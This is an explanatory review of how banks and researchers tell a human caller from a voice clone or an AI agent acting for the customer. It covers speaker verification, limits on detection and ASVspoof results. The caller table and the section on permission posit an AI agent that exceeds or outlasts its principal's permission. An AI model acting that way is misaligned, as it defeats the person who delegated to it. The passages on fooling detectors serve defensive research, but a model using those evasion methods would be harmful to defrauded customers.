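# Telling a person apart from an AI acting on their behalf

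## Who may be on the line: people, impostors and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, such as phoning a company, logging in to an account or buying something. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Some agents speak, and current software can give them a voice that listeners mistake for a human's, including that of a particular living person. A company that answers the phone therefore has to work out whether the caller is human and whether a familiar voice really comes from the person it sounds like. A newer problem is that an AI caller may have the customer's full permission, so refusing the call would also turn away the customer. Some researchers build software that detects synthetic speech, and others design ways for callers to prove who they are or who sent them.

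Suppose someone phones a bank and asks it to move money out of the account of a customer, Ana. The caller sounds like Ana or claims to be calling for her. AI agents already access bank accounts and phone businesses for their users, so the bank has to consider at least seven kinds of caller.

| Caller | Whose voice the bank hears | Is a human producing the speech? | Does Ana permit the transfer? |
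|---|---|---|---|
| Ana herself | Ana's | Yes | Yes |
| A human impostor | The impostor's, perhaps imitating Ana's | Yes | No |
| Ana, through an assistive, translated or enhanced voice | Ana's or a stock voice, depending on the tool | Partly: the message is Ana's, the sound comes from software | Yes |
| Ana's authorized agent in a stock voice | A voice that belongs to no customer | No | Yes |
| Ana's authorized agent in a synthetic copy of her voice | Ana's | No | Yes |
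| A criminal using a synthetic copy of Ana's voice | Ana's | No, or partly if the criminal talks and software changes the voice | No |
| An agent Ana authorized that now exceeds its permission | Ana's or a stock voice | No | No: she permitted something else |

The table mixes three questions. Asking whose voice it is separates Ana from a human impostor who cannot imitate her well, but not from the criminal's copy of her voice. It also groups her authorized agent with the impostor if the agent speaks in a stock voice. Asking whether a human is producing the speech separates Ana from the criminal's copy, but not from the human impostor. It also separates her from all her agents, whatever she has told them to do.

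Suppose the bank could answer both of those questions without error. A human speaking in Ana's voice would be Ana, unless the caller was a superb mimic. But a machine speaking in Ana's voice may be her authorized agent, the same agent after it has exceeded its authority, or a criminal's tool, and these are the callers the bank most needs to tell apart.

In the seven rows, only permission separates the transfers the bank should make from those it should refuse. Ana agrees to a particular amount and payee, perhaps with an end date, and her permission can lapse while the voice on the line stays the same. If she lets her agent pay the electricity bill and it starts sending money to a stranger, the same software with the same settings produces the voice in both calls. Banks already let a relative with power of attorney move money, even though the relative doesn't sound like the account holder.

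### How software speaks in someone's voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns text into speech. Voice conversion takes one person's speech and produces the same words in another voice. Either technique can produce a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators probably coined the term when they made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

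Older TTS systems needed hours of studio recordings from each speaker. Zero-shot cloning, the method that now dominates research, needs a few seconds because the system has already been trained on tens of thousands of hours of other people's speech. In the common design, a neural audio codec (software that compresses sound into a string of codes and rebuilds it) turns the short sample into codes. A model of the kind that generates text then takes those codes and the new sentence, and continues the string. The codec's decoder turns the continuation into sound in the sampled voice. King's example is VALL-E, which was trained on 50,000 hours of speech and works from a three-second sample. Its demonstrations do not reproduce a Scottish accent, and King suspects that such models can only recombine what their training data contains.

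These tools are now easy to get. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes openly licensed models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech, the fastest of which starts to speak after 97 milliseconds. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes another published model, which runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Longer samples still produce closer clones. In a test with four speakers, *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish text-to-speech system, gives a similarity score of 0.56 for clones from five seconds of audio and 0.64 to 0.67 for clones from 20 to 30 seconds. Voice conversion is now fast too. King cites a system with a delay of 71 milliseconds, short enough for a criminal to hold a live conversation in Ana's voice.

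King also notes that a business needs the speaker's permission to clone a voice, and can then generally ask for a much longer recording. Cloning from three seconds of audio is therefore a convenience for Ana's agent, but it may be the only way for a criminal with a snippet of her voicemail greeting to copy her voice. Developers know about this risk, and the ethics statement of *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists impersonation and attacks on voice checks among the possible uses of the system it describes.

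### Scores, thresholds and errors

Speaker verification automatically checks whether a caller's voice matches the enrolled voice of the person they claim to be. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, describes its two stages. At enrolment, software reduces a recording of the customer to a voiceprint, a list of numbers that summarizes the voice. At verification, it makes a voiceprint from the new call and measures how close the two are.

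A detector scores a recording as bona fide speech, which a human speaker produced, or as spoofed speech, which is synthetic or converted speech that someone presents as a human's. Researchers who protect automatic systems call a detector a countermeasure, and they tend to call spoofed speech a deepfake when its target is a human listener.

Both kinds of software produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a caller passes. Suppose a bank tests a detector on ten genuine and ten spoofed recordings, with scores from 0 to 100 and higher scores for speech that seems more human. The genuine recordings score 95, 92, 88, 85, 81, 77, 70, 64, 52 and 38. The spoofed ones score 74, 58, 45, 41, 33, 27, 22, 15, 9 and 4. Most genuine recordings score higher than most spoofed ones, but the groups overlap between 38 and 74, so any threshold would produce some errors.

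| Threshold to pass | False alarms (genuine callers rejected) | Missed spoofs (spoofed callers accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 55 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 60 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 75 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent. In the example, that threshold is 55 and the EER is 20%. The other common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine recording scores higher than a randomly chosen spoofed one. In the example, the genuine recording scores higher in 92 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

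An EER is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to using one. The threshold of 55 could be found only by someone who knew which recordings were genuine, and a bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in. The two errors are also rarely equally serious. In *ASVspoof 5*, an account of the main public competition for detectors, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) gave nearly twice as much weight to rejecting a genuine recording as to accepting a spoofed one. They also use the names of the errors the other way round, calling a rejected genuine recording a "miss" and an accepted spoof a "false alarm".

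### A matching voice from a machine

A high speaker-verification score is no evidence that a human is talking, because a good clone should also score high. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) observed this in forensic work. They gave a practicing Czech voice examiner twenty recordings in the voices of four public figures, some genuine and others wholly or partly synthetic. The examiner's software compared each one with a separate genuine recording and returned a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person speaks in both recordings than if two different people do.

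The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Four full clones from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, all scored below 1, and the examiner flagged every one as possibly synthetic. Four full clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs scored 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. Three of these fall within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner did not flag the two highest, despite knowing that the set contained synthetic speech and having been told to consider it. A test with one examiner and four speakers is too small to show how often this happens in casework, but it shows that clones from 2024 can get past a professional who is looking out for them.

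A voice clone can fail a voice match even if it differs only slightly from its target, and Gerstner used this to detect synthetic speech. The method uses TitaNet, a speaker verification model, and treats a poor match with the claimed speaker as a sign of synthesis. Although TitaNet was trained only on real speech, the method performed well, with an AUC of 0.91 on real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, and 0.98 on converted speech in the voices of 46 people from recorded video calls.

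But they depend on clones matching a person less closely than the person's own recordings do, and that gap is closing. Clark and colleagues measured how closely a new utterance resembled an earlier sample of the same speaker, on a scale of 0 to 100 and across 55 sets of recordings in many languages. Real recordings of the speaker averaged 73.8 and clones averaged 81.2. This is probably because a person's voice varies with the day and the microphone, while a clone copies a single sample. The clones' average is somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues had rewarded their model in training for scoring highly on the same similarity software that later graded it. Before that step, it scored 79.8. On recordings from less controlled settings, real speech still scored higher than the clones, by 79.3 to 77.3.

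### Speech that is partly human

A human is clearly producing the speech when Ana talks on an ordinary phone line, and clearly not when an agent reads out text. For cases in between, the answer depends on the definition used. The neural codecs that TTS systems use to make sound were first developed to compress audio for storage and transmission, and King expects that they may replace older formats in internet calls. Ana's own voice and a clone of it could then reach the bank through the same decoder.

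Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, measured how much the definition matters by testing detectors on spoofed speech and on genuine speech that had passed through a codec called EnCodec. One detector, trained without any such genuine speech, had an EER of 24.5%. Adding some to its training data under the label "bona fide" lowered the EER to about 6.6%, while adding it under the label "spoof" raised the EER to about 36.8%. Part of the gap arises because the test always counted this speech as genuine, but Ana would count it as genuine too.

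Researchers disagree on how to label such speech. Some mark it as spoofed so that detectors learn the traces codecs leave. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) labels it bona fide, on the ground that the processing doesn't change what the speaker said or how they said it. The choice matters for the third row of the table of callers. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, includes a trial on real speech that had gone through enhancement software, and the detector marked 82% of it as fake. That is one detector on one collection, but a customer whose headset cleans up her voice has reason to worry. A customer who cannot speak and types her words into a TTS program is worse off, because all the sound she sends is synthetic.

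### Why anti-spoofing leaves out permission

Research on detectors began as a way to protect speaker verification. *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures* (2019) cites a 1999 conference paper on "technical impostor techniques". According to King, the first attacks worked so well, even though the speech sounded poor by modern standards, because the statistical models that generated it closely resembled those that verified speakers. Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and Simonchik (2017) note in *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic Speaker Verification System* that even verification systems with a low EER remained open to spoofing. A system that is good at telling people apart may never have encountered synthetic speech.

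The speech-research conference Interspeech held a special session in 2013 on spoofing automatic speaker verification (ASV), which led to the ASVspoof competitions. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) recounts that the first, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the next, in 2017, covered replay, in which an attacker plays back a recording of the real person.

In the part of the latest competition that combines detection with speaker verification, Wang and colleagues sort recordings into genuine speech by the claimed speaker, genuine speech by someone else, and spoofed speech. A system should accept only the first. Under these rules, Ana's authorized agent speaking in a clone of her voice is a spoof, as is the criminal's clone, so a system with a perfect score would refuse both. Refusing all synthetic speech made sense for a voice password, since a customer had no reason to send a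 synthetic voice to her own bank.

Gerstner, who works at the US National Security Agency, starts from the opposite case, in which incoming audio "may be known to be synthetic, but possibly not authorized". The proposed check tests whether the talking style behind a synthetic version of Ana's voice is her own or that of somebody else speaking through it. This covers only some of the cases in the table. Gerstner's separate test of real against synthetic speech excludes assistive voices, and an agent that reads out generated text has no human talker whose style could be compared with Ana's. That agent's authority, if any, comes from Ana's instructions, so the bank would need some record of them, such as a delegation credential, a signed statement of what she lets the agent do and for how long.

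## Theory: what a recording can and cannot reveal

Suppose a bank has only the sound of a call and wants to know whether software produced it. Statisticians treat this as a choice between two distributions. Some recordings are more common among human speakers and others among synthetic voices, and the bank has to guess which population this one came from. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) frames the detection of all AI-generated content this way, as a hypothesis test between a natural distribution and an AI one. This framing implies a limit on how well any detector can perform.

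### Total variation distance and the best possible detector

The limit on how well anyone can tell human recordings from synthetic ones depends on the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions. TV is the largest gap, over all yes-or-no properties of a recording, between the share of human recordings that have the property and the share of synthetic ones that do. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It also equals half the sum, over all possible recordings, of the absolute difference between a recording's probabilities under the two distributions.

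Suppose that human and synthetic speech differ only in how often a breath comes before the first word, which happens in 75% of human recordings and 25% of synthetic ones. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.5. The bank can do no better than flag recordings without a breath, which catches 75% of synthetic calls and wrongly flags 25% of genuine ones.

A detector's verdict is itself a yes-or-no property, so the share of synthetic calls it catches can exceed the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to derive a ceiling on the AUC of any detector of AI-written text. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, inside a square with sides of length 1. Random guessing gives the diagonal. Since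 the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, it must miss a right-angled triangle in the top left corner, whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the square gives

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. TV also limits the other measures a bank might care about. The two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV (Le Cam's lemma), so the EER is at least (1 − TV)/2.

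| TV | Highest possible AUC | Lowest possible EER | Most synthetic calls a detector can catch while rejecting 1% of genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 5.5% | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues use a total variation distance of 0.89 to show how demanding reliable detection is. Even at the corresponding AUC of 0.994, a bank with 100,000 genuine calls a day would turn away 1,000 customers and miss a tenth of the synthetic calls.

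The best possible detector scores each recording by the likelihood ratio between the human and synthetic distributions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that this detector's ROC curve lies on or above that of any other. The curve always reaches the ceiling at the threshold with the smallest sum of errors, but it often falls below the ceiling elsewhere. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that for any distribution of human text, there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the ceiling along the whole curve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, incorrectly claims that the likelihood-ratio detector does so for every pair of distributions. In the breath example, the best possible AUC is 0.75, below the ceiling of 0.875.

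### How close synthetic speech is to human speech

The formula converts a distance into a ceiling on detection, but it doesn't give the distance between today's synthetic speech and human speech. Detector tests provide only a lower limit on that distance. If a detector has an EER of 5% on a set of recordings, the two kinds of speech in that set must be at least 0.9 apart. A poor score doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better detector might find a difference that the first one missed. Listeners' failure to hear a difference doesn't show it either, because TV counts every measurable difference, including those in frequency bands that listeners barely notice.

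*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of three neural codecs, including EnCodec. All three left such strong traces at high frequencies that a simple statistical model detected them about as well as deep neural networks did. But both kinds of model failed on recordings unlike their training data, so even a large difference is not much use to a bank that doesn't know where to look for it.

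Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as generators improve, and they offer two experiments as evidence, both on text rather than speech. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-symbol sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the source. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to simplify the calculation. The distance again fell as the models grew. But merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the second experiment cannot show that the full distance is small.

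Software usually makes its random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes them from a starting number called a seed. Its possible outputs are therefore a fixed list, and a human would almost never produce anything on that list by chance, so TV is close to 1 for all generated content. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which anyone who wants to avoid detection can randomize. They prove that the ceiling rises by a negligible amount for any detector that runs in a reasonable time, so the useful distance is the one that a practical computation can find.

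There is also no single distance to measure between human and synthetic voices. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI text, points out that human prose has no single distribution across contexts, and asks how close a plausible human distribution could come to a plausible AI one. Recordings of human voices also vary with the speaker's age, accent and health, and with the microphone. Synthetic voices vary with the generator, which the attacker chooses. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that designers of text detectors can query AI systems and study their output. A bank can do that with commercial voice services, but not with a model that a criminal has modified in private. For this reason, *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that security depends on a detector's worst-case performance,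 not its average score.

### Longer calls and repeated calls

Chakraborty and colleagues responded to pessimism about detection by pointing out that a detector may have more than one sample, such as the hundreds of posts a social media account may contain. Even if single posts by humans and machines are hard to tell apart, small differences accumulate over a collection, and the total variation distance between human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

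In the breath example, suppose the breath occurs in 60% of human recordings and 40% of synthetic ones, so that TV is 0.2. With one recording, the best rule is wrong 40% of the time. If the bank applies the rule to 25 independent recordings from the same source and goes with the majority result, it is wrong about 15% of the time, and with 101 recordings about 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues' proof gives a formula for the number of samples needed to reach a given AUC, (1/TV²) × ln(2/(1 − AUC)). For an AUC of 0.9, this comes to about 75 samples when TV is 0.2 and 300 when TV is 0.1. The proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUC ceiling, so the formula is a better guide to how the number of samples grows, quadrupling when TV halves, than to the number itself.

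Their experiments on text support this. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two independent passages instead of one. Paraphrasing the machine's text with another program reduced detection by about 15%, but longer passages still improved it.

Such gains depend on the samples being independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document usually resemble each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on the same assignment. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, criticizes the original bound for ignoring the number and length of the available texts. That criticism leaves open how much new information each text adds.

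A phone call is close to the worst case for the method because its sentences all share one voice, one microphone or voice model, and one line. Suppose the breath is a habit of the voice, so that 60% of human speakers always take it and the others never do, while software gives the habit to 40% of its voices. Sentences after the first then add no information about the breath, and the bank is still wrong 40% of the time after a hundred of them.

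Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, using a number ρ between 0 and 1 for how strongly each sample follows the average of the earlier ones. The required number of samples rises with ρ. If every sentence in a call depends on the earlier ones, the formula in their proof has a solution only when ρ is less than about half of TV. With a TV of 0.2, a ρ of 0.1 removes the guarantee, however long the call lasts. Weaker guarantees may be possible, since the formula is conservative.

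A bank could get more nearly independent samples by pooling calls, for instance fifty calls from one number in the voices of fifty customers. The pooled calls would be evidence about whoever uses the number. Pooling works only if one source made all the calls, and a criminal can defeat it by changing numbers or by mixing synthetic calls with calls from human accomplices.

### Why permission is not in the sound

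To decide whether Ana permits a transfer, the bank has to compare recordings from authorized agents with recordings from unauthorized ones. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem covers this case too, because it holds for any two distributions. Suppose both kinds of agent use the same voice software with the same settings and the same sample of Ana's voice, and speak the same words. Each possible recording is then as likely to come from one as from the other. TV is 0, the highest possible AUC is 0.5, and a longer call doesn't help, because Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies only when TV is greater than zero.

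Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a call is permitted, after the bank hears it, equal the odds before the call multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the recording. If every recording is equally likely from both kinds of agent, that ratio is always 1, so the probability of permission after the call (the posterior) equals the probability before it (the prior), however good the detector is.

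Suppose that out of 1,000 calls in customers' voices, 900 come from the customers themselves, 80 from authorized AI agents and 20 from criminals using voice clones. Overall, 98% of the calls are permitted. A perfect detector flags the 100 synthetic calls, of which only 80% are permitted. The detector has identified a riskier group of calls, but further analysis of the sound will not change the 80%. The bank can refuse all 100 calls and turn away 80 authorized agents, or accept them all and let in 20 criminals.

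In practice, the two kinds of agent may not sound exactly alike. Criminals and honest customers may favour different products. Wang and colleagues describe growing interest in source tracing, which tries to identify the software behind a synthetic recording. This could help a bank until criminals switch to the products customers use. An authorized agent may also have a longer and cleaner sample of Ana's voice to copy. Some researchers try to work out from the speech who is driving a synthetic voice.

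A recording cannot reveal that a person has withdrawn an agent's permission if the agent doesn't know. Suppose Ana allows her agent to pay her electricity bill, then withdraws the permission at two o'clock. The message doesn't reach the agent, which phones the bank at three. The software, voice sample and words are the same as they would have been if she had not withdrawn permission. If the random seed were also the same, the two possible recordings would match bit for bit, and no analysis could separate them. If the bank believes that one permission in 200 has lapsed by the time an agent uses it, listening to the call leaves its estimate of the risk at 0.5%. The bank could find out whether Ana's permission is still valid by checking a list of withdrawn permissions, without listening to the call.

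Calls carry information besides the quality of the sound. A criminal is more likely than Ana's agent to ask for a transfer to a new payee, and the bank may also know the calling number, the device and the usual time of such calls. Each clue has its own likelihood ratio. For the synthetic calls above, the odds of permission are 4 to 1. If 5% of authorized agents and 60% of criminals ask to pay someone new, such a request cuts the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of permission. If the call also comes from a number that the agent has used before, which is true of 90% of authorized agents and 10% of criminals, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which would be wrong for a criminal who has taken over the agent's account and always calls from the familiar number.

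Context can therefore help a great deal in telling Ana's agent from a criminal. It helps much less with a lapsed permission, because the agent that phones at three o'clock still uses its usual number to pay the usual bill. If an agent exceeds its permission, the bank may be able to tell from the request, but only if it knows what Ana allowed.

### Genuine speech with the traces of synthesis

The theory also assumes that every recording is clearly either human or synthetic. Text-to-speech and voice conversion software typically generates a description of the sound, such as its pitch and timbre over time, and then uses a vocoder to turn that description into a waveform. A neural codec's decoder does a similar job, so it can leave similar traces in genuine speech that passes through it.

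Wang and colleagues, who organized the ASVspoof 5 competition, report that some participants questioned its definition of spoofed speech because the test recordings included genuine speech that had passed through EnCodec, a neural codec. The organizers defined spoofed speech by its origin, as speech generated with text-to-speech or voice conversion. They accept, however, that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a spoof, and that neural enhancement software may add such traces too. They consider the distinction between genuine and spoofed speech to be "arguably narrowing" and think the definition should change with the technology.

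Cuccovillo and colleagues argue that most detectors learned to recognize this last step rather than synthesis itself. They cite findings that detectors rely on silences, background noise and frequency bands that contain little speech. They also ran recent detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 test set after passing the genuine recordings through various neural codecs. The detectors did significantly worse with every codec except the Descript Audio Codec. Anyone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can therefore easily make it look fake to a detector by running it through a codec.

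If all synthetic speech has neural codec traces and a bank's detector looks only for those traces, it will also reject genuine callers whose phones or apps use a neural codec. If 30% of genuine callers use one, the detector rejects that 30%. If the phone network puts every call through such a codec, the traces are equally common in both groups and the detector is useless. Other differences may survive, for example in rhythm and intonation, and Cuccovillo and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on them. But processing two distributions in the same way can never increase the total variation distance between them, so a codec on every line cannot make synthetic speech easier to detect overall.

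*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a training method that keeps a recording's label the same after it passes through a codec. The detector trains on pairs of recordings, with and without the codec, and learns to represent both in the same way. Cuccovillo and colleagues would also keep the label "natural" for real speech run through a vocoder, and they propose that a good detector should accept as natural every file in collections made up entirely of such speech. Xiao and colleagues found that the better label depends on the codec's purpose. If the codec was designed for speech synthesis, detectors learn more when genuine speech that has passed through it is labeled "spoof".

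No single correction is likely to work for all codecs. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested their effect on genuine and spoofed speech separately. Codecs that encode only the sound caused errors mainly on genuine speech, while X-Codec, which also encodes information about meaning, caused comparatively more errors on spoofed speech.

Defining the classes by origin also leaves some cases in doubt. King describes speech editing, in which software changes some of the words in a recording or fills in a part made inaudible by noise. If a criminal replaces only the payee's name in a recording of Ana giving payment instructions, nearly all of the sound is still her own speech, and a detector that gives the whole recording one score may accept it.

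## Benchmark experiments: how speech detectors work and how they have scored since 2015

The distance between human and synthetic speech limits how accurate any detector can be, but only experiments show how well actual detectors perform. Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of genuine and spoofed recordings. In benchmark contests, developers submit a score for each recording without knowing which ones are genuine, and the organizers calculate the error rates. The best-known series, ASVspoof, has run five times since 2015.

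### From waveform to score

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that tracks the air pressure at the microphone, usually 16,000 times per second. A detector's front end uses the waveform to compute features, which are measurements that may differ between human and synthetic speech. The back-end classifier then turns the features into a score.

Early front ends computed features that engineers had chosen by hand. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical example, a baseline that the organizers of that year's contest supplied for teams to beat. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 30 milliseconds and measures the energy of each window in 70 frequency bands. Placed side by side, these measurements form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The baseline condenses each window to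 19 numbers that describe the shape of its spectrum, then adds the window's energy and the speed at which these values change.

The baseline's classifier has two statistical models, one of genuine speech and one of spoofed speech. Each gives a probability for the observed features, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The ratio estimates the likelihood ratio that the best possible detector would use, but its accuracy is limited by the features and the training examples.

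Features chosen by hand may miss the one trace that reveals a synthesizer, so end-to-end networks learn their own features from the waveform. RawNet2 passes the waveform through a fixed bank of filters, six blocks of learned layers and a recurrent layer that summarizes the recording over time. AASIST links moments in time and frequency bands in a graph and learns which of them to compare. On the telephone task of the 2021 contest, Yamagishi and colleagues measured an EER of 9.5% for RawNet2 and 19.3% for the baseline with two statistical models. But another baseline, which combined much the same hand-made features with a neural classifier, had an EER of 9.3%, so most of the gain probably came from the classifier.

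Most leading detectors now use front ends that other researchers have already trained, such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. During this pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden parts of each recording from the rest. The recordings need no labels, so the network can learn from many thousands of hours of ordinary speech. Detector developers then attach a classifier and train it on labeled genuine and spoofed recordings, often adjusting the front end at the same time.

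Pre-training helps because labeled examples are scarce and lack variety. The ASVspoof 2019 training set for synthetic speech, which contestants had to use again in 2021, contains only 2,580 genuine recordings by 20 speakers. A network trained from scratch on such a set may separate genuine from synthetic speech by accidental features of those few voices and recordings. A pre-trained front end already represents a wide range of ordinary speech, so the detector only needs the labeled examples to learn which differences indicate synthesis.

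*Teffic-Audio* (Amphion Team, 2026) describes a current detector of this kind. The front end turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound, with 1,024 numbers in each. A pooling layer combines these into one vector by taking weighted averages and standard deviations over time, and it learns which moments to weight more heavily. A small classifier then uses that vector to estimate the probability that the recording is spoofed.

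The Amphion Team trained this detector on 14 collections of spoofed speech, most of which also contain genuine speech, and on about 1.9 million other genuine recordings. They sampled equally from each known generator so that the largest collections didn't dominate, and distorted about half of the recordings with effects such as echo, noise, compression or lost data packets. The detector's EER over 14 public test sets is 1.45%, the lowest of any public system on that leaderboard. Several of those test sets come from the same projects as its training data, so the figure doesn't measure performance on wholly unfamiliar speech. A version with only four of the front end's 24 main layers still had an EER of 3.3%, which suggests the choice of training data matters more than the size of the network.

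Many teams also combine several detectors, usually by averaging their scores. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) won a 2026 contest with the system described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, which used four front ends with weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.225. If the four classifiers give spoofing probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for a recording, the combined probability is 0.695. Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two of the four front ends led to different verdicts on just 148 of 10,080 test recordings, and Kim and colleagues think most of the 148 were the hardest type of fake.

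### The first four contests

The results of the contests from 2015 to 2021 are out of date because better synthesizers and detectors have replaced the ones tested. But each contest exposed a weakness that later organizers had to account for.

In 2015, sixteen teams trained their detectors on spoofs from five text-to-speech and voice conversion algorithms. The survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) explains that the test set contained spoofs from those five algorithms and five others. The detectors were almost perfect on the algorithms they had trained on but very poor on one unfamiliar text-to-speech system. According to King, they had overfitted to low-level traces of particular signal processing methods. Researchers soon responded with better features called constant-Q cepstral coefficients, which describe low frequencies in finer detail than high ones, and many later detectors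 used them.

The 2017 contest, on replay attacks, drew 49 teams, and its recordings covered 42 speakers and 61 combinations of recording device, playback device and surroundings. The best system combined several features and classifiers, as most winning systems have done since. Researchers later found digital silence in some recordings and telephone artifacts in others, either of which could make the task trivial and let a detector score well without learning much about replay.

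The 2019 contest, with 63 teams, combined replay, text-to-speech and voice conversion for the first time, and its spoofs included the output of deep neural networks such as WaveNet and Tacotron. The organizers also introduced a measure that *ASVspoof 2019* calls the tandem detection cost function, which scores a detector by its effect on a speaker verification system working alongside it. A spoof that sounds nothing like Ana does little harm at a bank that also checks whether the voice is hers, so the measure penalizes a detector less for missing it.

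In 2021 the organizers made the tests more realistic. For one task they sent genuine and spoofed recordings over internet calls and the ordinary phone network, and for another they compressed them with the formats that social media sites use. They released no new training data, so the 54 teams had to train on clean recordings from 2019. Detectors did well on the telephone task, where the best team had an EER of 1.3%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *ASVspoof 2021* that detection was harder on lines that carry only a narrow band of frequencies, especially for one voice conversion attack. But the spoofs in this task came from the same 13 algorithms as the 2019 test set, so it didn't test detectors on new synthesizers.

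The deepfake task included spoofs from more than 100 algorithms. During a practice phase, when teams could submit repeatedly and see their results, the best EER fell below 1%, but no team achieved an EER below 15% in the final test. Spoofs from neural vocoders were harder to detect than those from older ones, but unfamiliar genuine speech was the biggest problem. When the genuine recordings came from the same source as the training data, the winning system had an EER of 0.55% against all the spoofs, including those from unfamiliar algorithms. When they came from a 2018 voice conversion contest, its EER was 23.4%. The system had apparently learned to recognize one collection of human recordings, so it would be of little use to a bank, whose customers call from many different phones and rooms.

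The test also included a hidden set of recordings from which Liu and colleagues had removed the silences. The detectors did much worse on these, particularly when the spoofs came from text-to-speech software. The genuine recordings had long silences at the start and end, which voice conversion reproduces and text-to-speech doesn't. Detectors could therefore use the length of the silence as a clue, and a criminal could defeat that clue with an audio editor.

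Results in the replay task also depended on training conditions. Teams trained their detectors on replays in simulated rooms, and the best EER in real rooms was 24%. The 2021 rules barred pre-trained front ends. King reports that researchers who tried one on the same data after the contest, adjusting it on spoofed speech, got lower error rates than any contestant.

### How ASVspoof 5 worked

The organizers of the 2024 contest, ASVspoof 5, took several of these problems into account in its design (Wang et al., 2024). Earlier contests had used high-quality recordings of about 100 speakers. ASVspoof 5 used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and surroundings. The organizers also cut the silences from the beginning and end of the test recordings.

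| Part of the collection | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Spoofed recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development (for tuning) | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation (detection task) | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or attack appears in more than one part, although some evaluation attacks are variants of development ones. Two groups of volunteers produced the spoofs. The organizers trained provisional detectors on the first group's output, and the second group then tuned its synthesizers against those detectors. In seven of the 16 evaluation attacks, contributors also altered the synthetic speech to mislead a detector, a speaker verification system or both.

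The 53 teams could enter under two sets of rules. The closed condition allowed them to train detectors only on the contest's own data. The open condition also allowed outside data and pre-trained front ends, if these did not overlap with the evaluation set. One track tested detectors alone, and the other tested complete systems that also had to reject human impostors.

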